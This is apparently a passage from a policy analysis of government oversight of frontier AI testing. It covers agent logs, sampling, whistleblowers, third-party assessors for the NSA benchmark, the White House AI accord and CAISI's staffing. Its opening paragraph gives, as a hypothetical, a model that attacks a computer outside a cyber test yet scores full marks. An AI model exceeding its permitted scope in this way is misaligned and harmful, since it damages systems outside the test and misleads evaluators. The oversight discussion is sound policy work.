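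Raw logs can reveal failures that a score doesn't show. Researcher Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on testing AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier tests would check whether the booking was correct, but the agent might have made a huge mistake along the way that only a record of all its steps would show. In a cyber test, a model could attack a computer outside the test, then reach its target and score full marks.

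The logs are hard to check because they are so long. In UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview, a single attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. Much of that is text the model rereads as it works, but even if only 1% were new, the new text would be 750,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*. Officials would have to search the logs with software or read samples. Samples work well only for common problems. If 2% of a company's test runs contain a hidden failure, five random runs have about a 10% chance of including one, and officials would need 100 runs to raise the chance to 87%.

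An employee who worked on a test could tell officials about it even if the company never mentioned it and no log shows it. Staff may also know that a manager ended a test early or that a worrying result changed after an internal argument. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But an employee may know about only one team's work, and may mistake an ordinary disagreement for a cover-up. Officials should treat such a report as a reason to request specific records and check the report against them.

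### Outside assessors for the NSA's benchmark

The government's side also needs checks. The Federation of American Scientists objected that nobody outside the NSA validates the agency's benchmark, and in October 2026 it proposed two ways to strengthen Executive Order 14409.

First, the Defense Department would appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Universities, non-profits and companies run these centres under contract. Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that they provide research the government cannot get effectively from its own staff or the private sector alone, and that each has a long-term relationship with the agency that supports it. The federation named four candidates:

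- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which the government authorises cloud services after an independent assessor has examined them. Under FedRAMP, a cloud company normally pays its own assessor, but the research centres would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed.

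The proposal would add a second expert opinion on the benchmark and the scores. For example, an assessor might find that one of the NSA's tasks is broken and no model could complete it, which would make every model look weaker than it is. If the NSA and the assessor scored the same model separately and disagreed, officials would learn that the result was unreliable before they acted on it. Developers and allied governments would also have more reason to trust a classified score they could not inspect.

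The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. This argument is convincing about money but less convincing about time, because the assessor would have to fit into a review of 30 days or fewer. However, the centres could do most of the work on the benchmark before any company submits a model.

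The centres' independence would also have limits. They would have no financial stake in a developer's success, but they would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. So while they would be well placed to find a scoring error, they might be slower to complain if the NSA wanted to keep a model's discoveries for its own hacking operations.

Under the second proposal, NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, which might include running a power network or maintaining widely used software. An excluded water company could cite them and ask why a similar company had got the model. The criteria would help show whether officials and developers had treated applicants equally, without revealing anything about a model's capabilities.

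In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists calls on the Commerce Department to sponsor a new research centre of this kind, arguing that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work. A new laboratory would take longer to set up than an arrangement with existing centres, but it could build expertise in AI that CAISI has struggled to keep.

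### What the White House accord would tell officials

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which describes four layers of control for each company (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks in cyber security, biology and chemistry. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

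The meeting on 3 December set dates for some of this, as CNA (2026) reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

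The auditors could therefore start a month before the minimum standards exist. They could use the time to learn how each company works, but an audit finished in January would provide little evidence of whether the company met the new standards.

The larger limitation is that the reports go to the board. Neither the four layers nor the December dates require a company to send the government an audit report, a test result or notice of a new model. Before a release, officials would learn from the accord that the company had an auditor and some standards, but not whether the model could take over a hospital's network.

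An auditor might not learn that either. The accord asks for independent assessments of whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In the invented example, the testers followed their plan, recorded 9 successes in 50 runs and told their managers, and the filters worked as designed. An auditor could correctly report that every control had worked, even though the model would be just as capable of the attack as before.

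The accord could still make briefings more reliable if officials asked for the audit reports. A company would be taking a risk if it told the government its filters had never failed when its auditor had told the board that they had. The companies could also hire auditors who repeat capability tests, because the accord allows for an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. They have not publicly promised to share the results with officials.

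Trump defends the accord by arguing that AI companies should police themselves. He called it morally binding, although it creates no new legal requirements. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it was a significant positive step and should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. The companies also committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them, and acknowledged in the text that it may make sense to turn them into law later. Speed is a reasonable argument for the accord, because the companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while every federal bill on frontier models was still waiting in Congress.

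Enforcement is weaker. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The December meeting produced deadlines, but the reported plan leaves each company's board to review the company's compliance. Outside pressure may help a little, because a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it will have to explain why to Congress or a state attorney general. WilmerHale warns companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure those commitments match what they tell the authorities.

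In the December statement, officials and the companies also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may be right, but the public would need the evidence behind it to check it, just as officials need more than a company's conclusion about its own model.

### Whether the receiving offices can do the work

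The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies that the British institute has roughly $80 million. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's whole budget would cover 40 people and UK AISI's would cover 320. Actual staffing will be lower at both because they also have to pay for tests and computing, but the comparison gives an idea of how many models each could examine at once. CAISI has agreements with five developers, several of which release models every few months.

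CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, became its director in April 2026 and was out after four days. Tom's Hardware relayed a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary.

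The administration has given CAISI prominent assignments but has not always involved it in the work. In May NIST called it the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Two months later the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for software flaws. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out that the White House did not list CAISI among the participants. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro but revealed little about how it evaluates models. In August members of Congress asked why it had stopped publishing its reports.

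In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

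That explanation is plausible. Developers complained that they did not know whom to contact, and the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic without an interagency review. Other defenders of the change told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also press for findings that hurt a company the president dislikes. The testers could protect their work by signing and dating a written finding before it goes to the White House, so a later inquiry could see whether anyone had changed it.

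The removal of Burns is the clearest sign of possible favouritism, because Burns had worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI but the reported concern was only about Anthropic. There is still a respectable argument for the removal, since a director who has recently worked for a developer might be too lenient with that company's models or too hard on its rivals'. An even-handed rule would keep any new official away from decisions about a former employer for a fixed period, and would let CAISI hire people from the leading companies, where much of the relevant expertise is.

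Companies may also seek favour. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine developers' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project. No public evidence shows that a donation has affected a test or a release. But because the reviews are secret, such influence is hard to rule out, and an honest official would have trouble proving that a company had received no special treatment.

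Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing still has if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. Government testers have access to classified knowledge and do not depend on the developer for their income. These advantages matter little if the government cannot pay for enough tests. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent, industry-led body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers. Such a body could have far more money than CAISI, but companies would have to accept results they could not control. Officials would also still need access to the models for any test that uses classified information.
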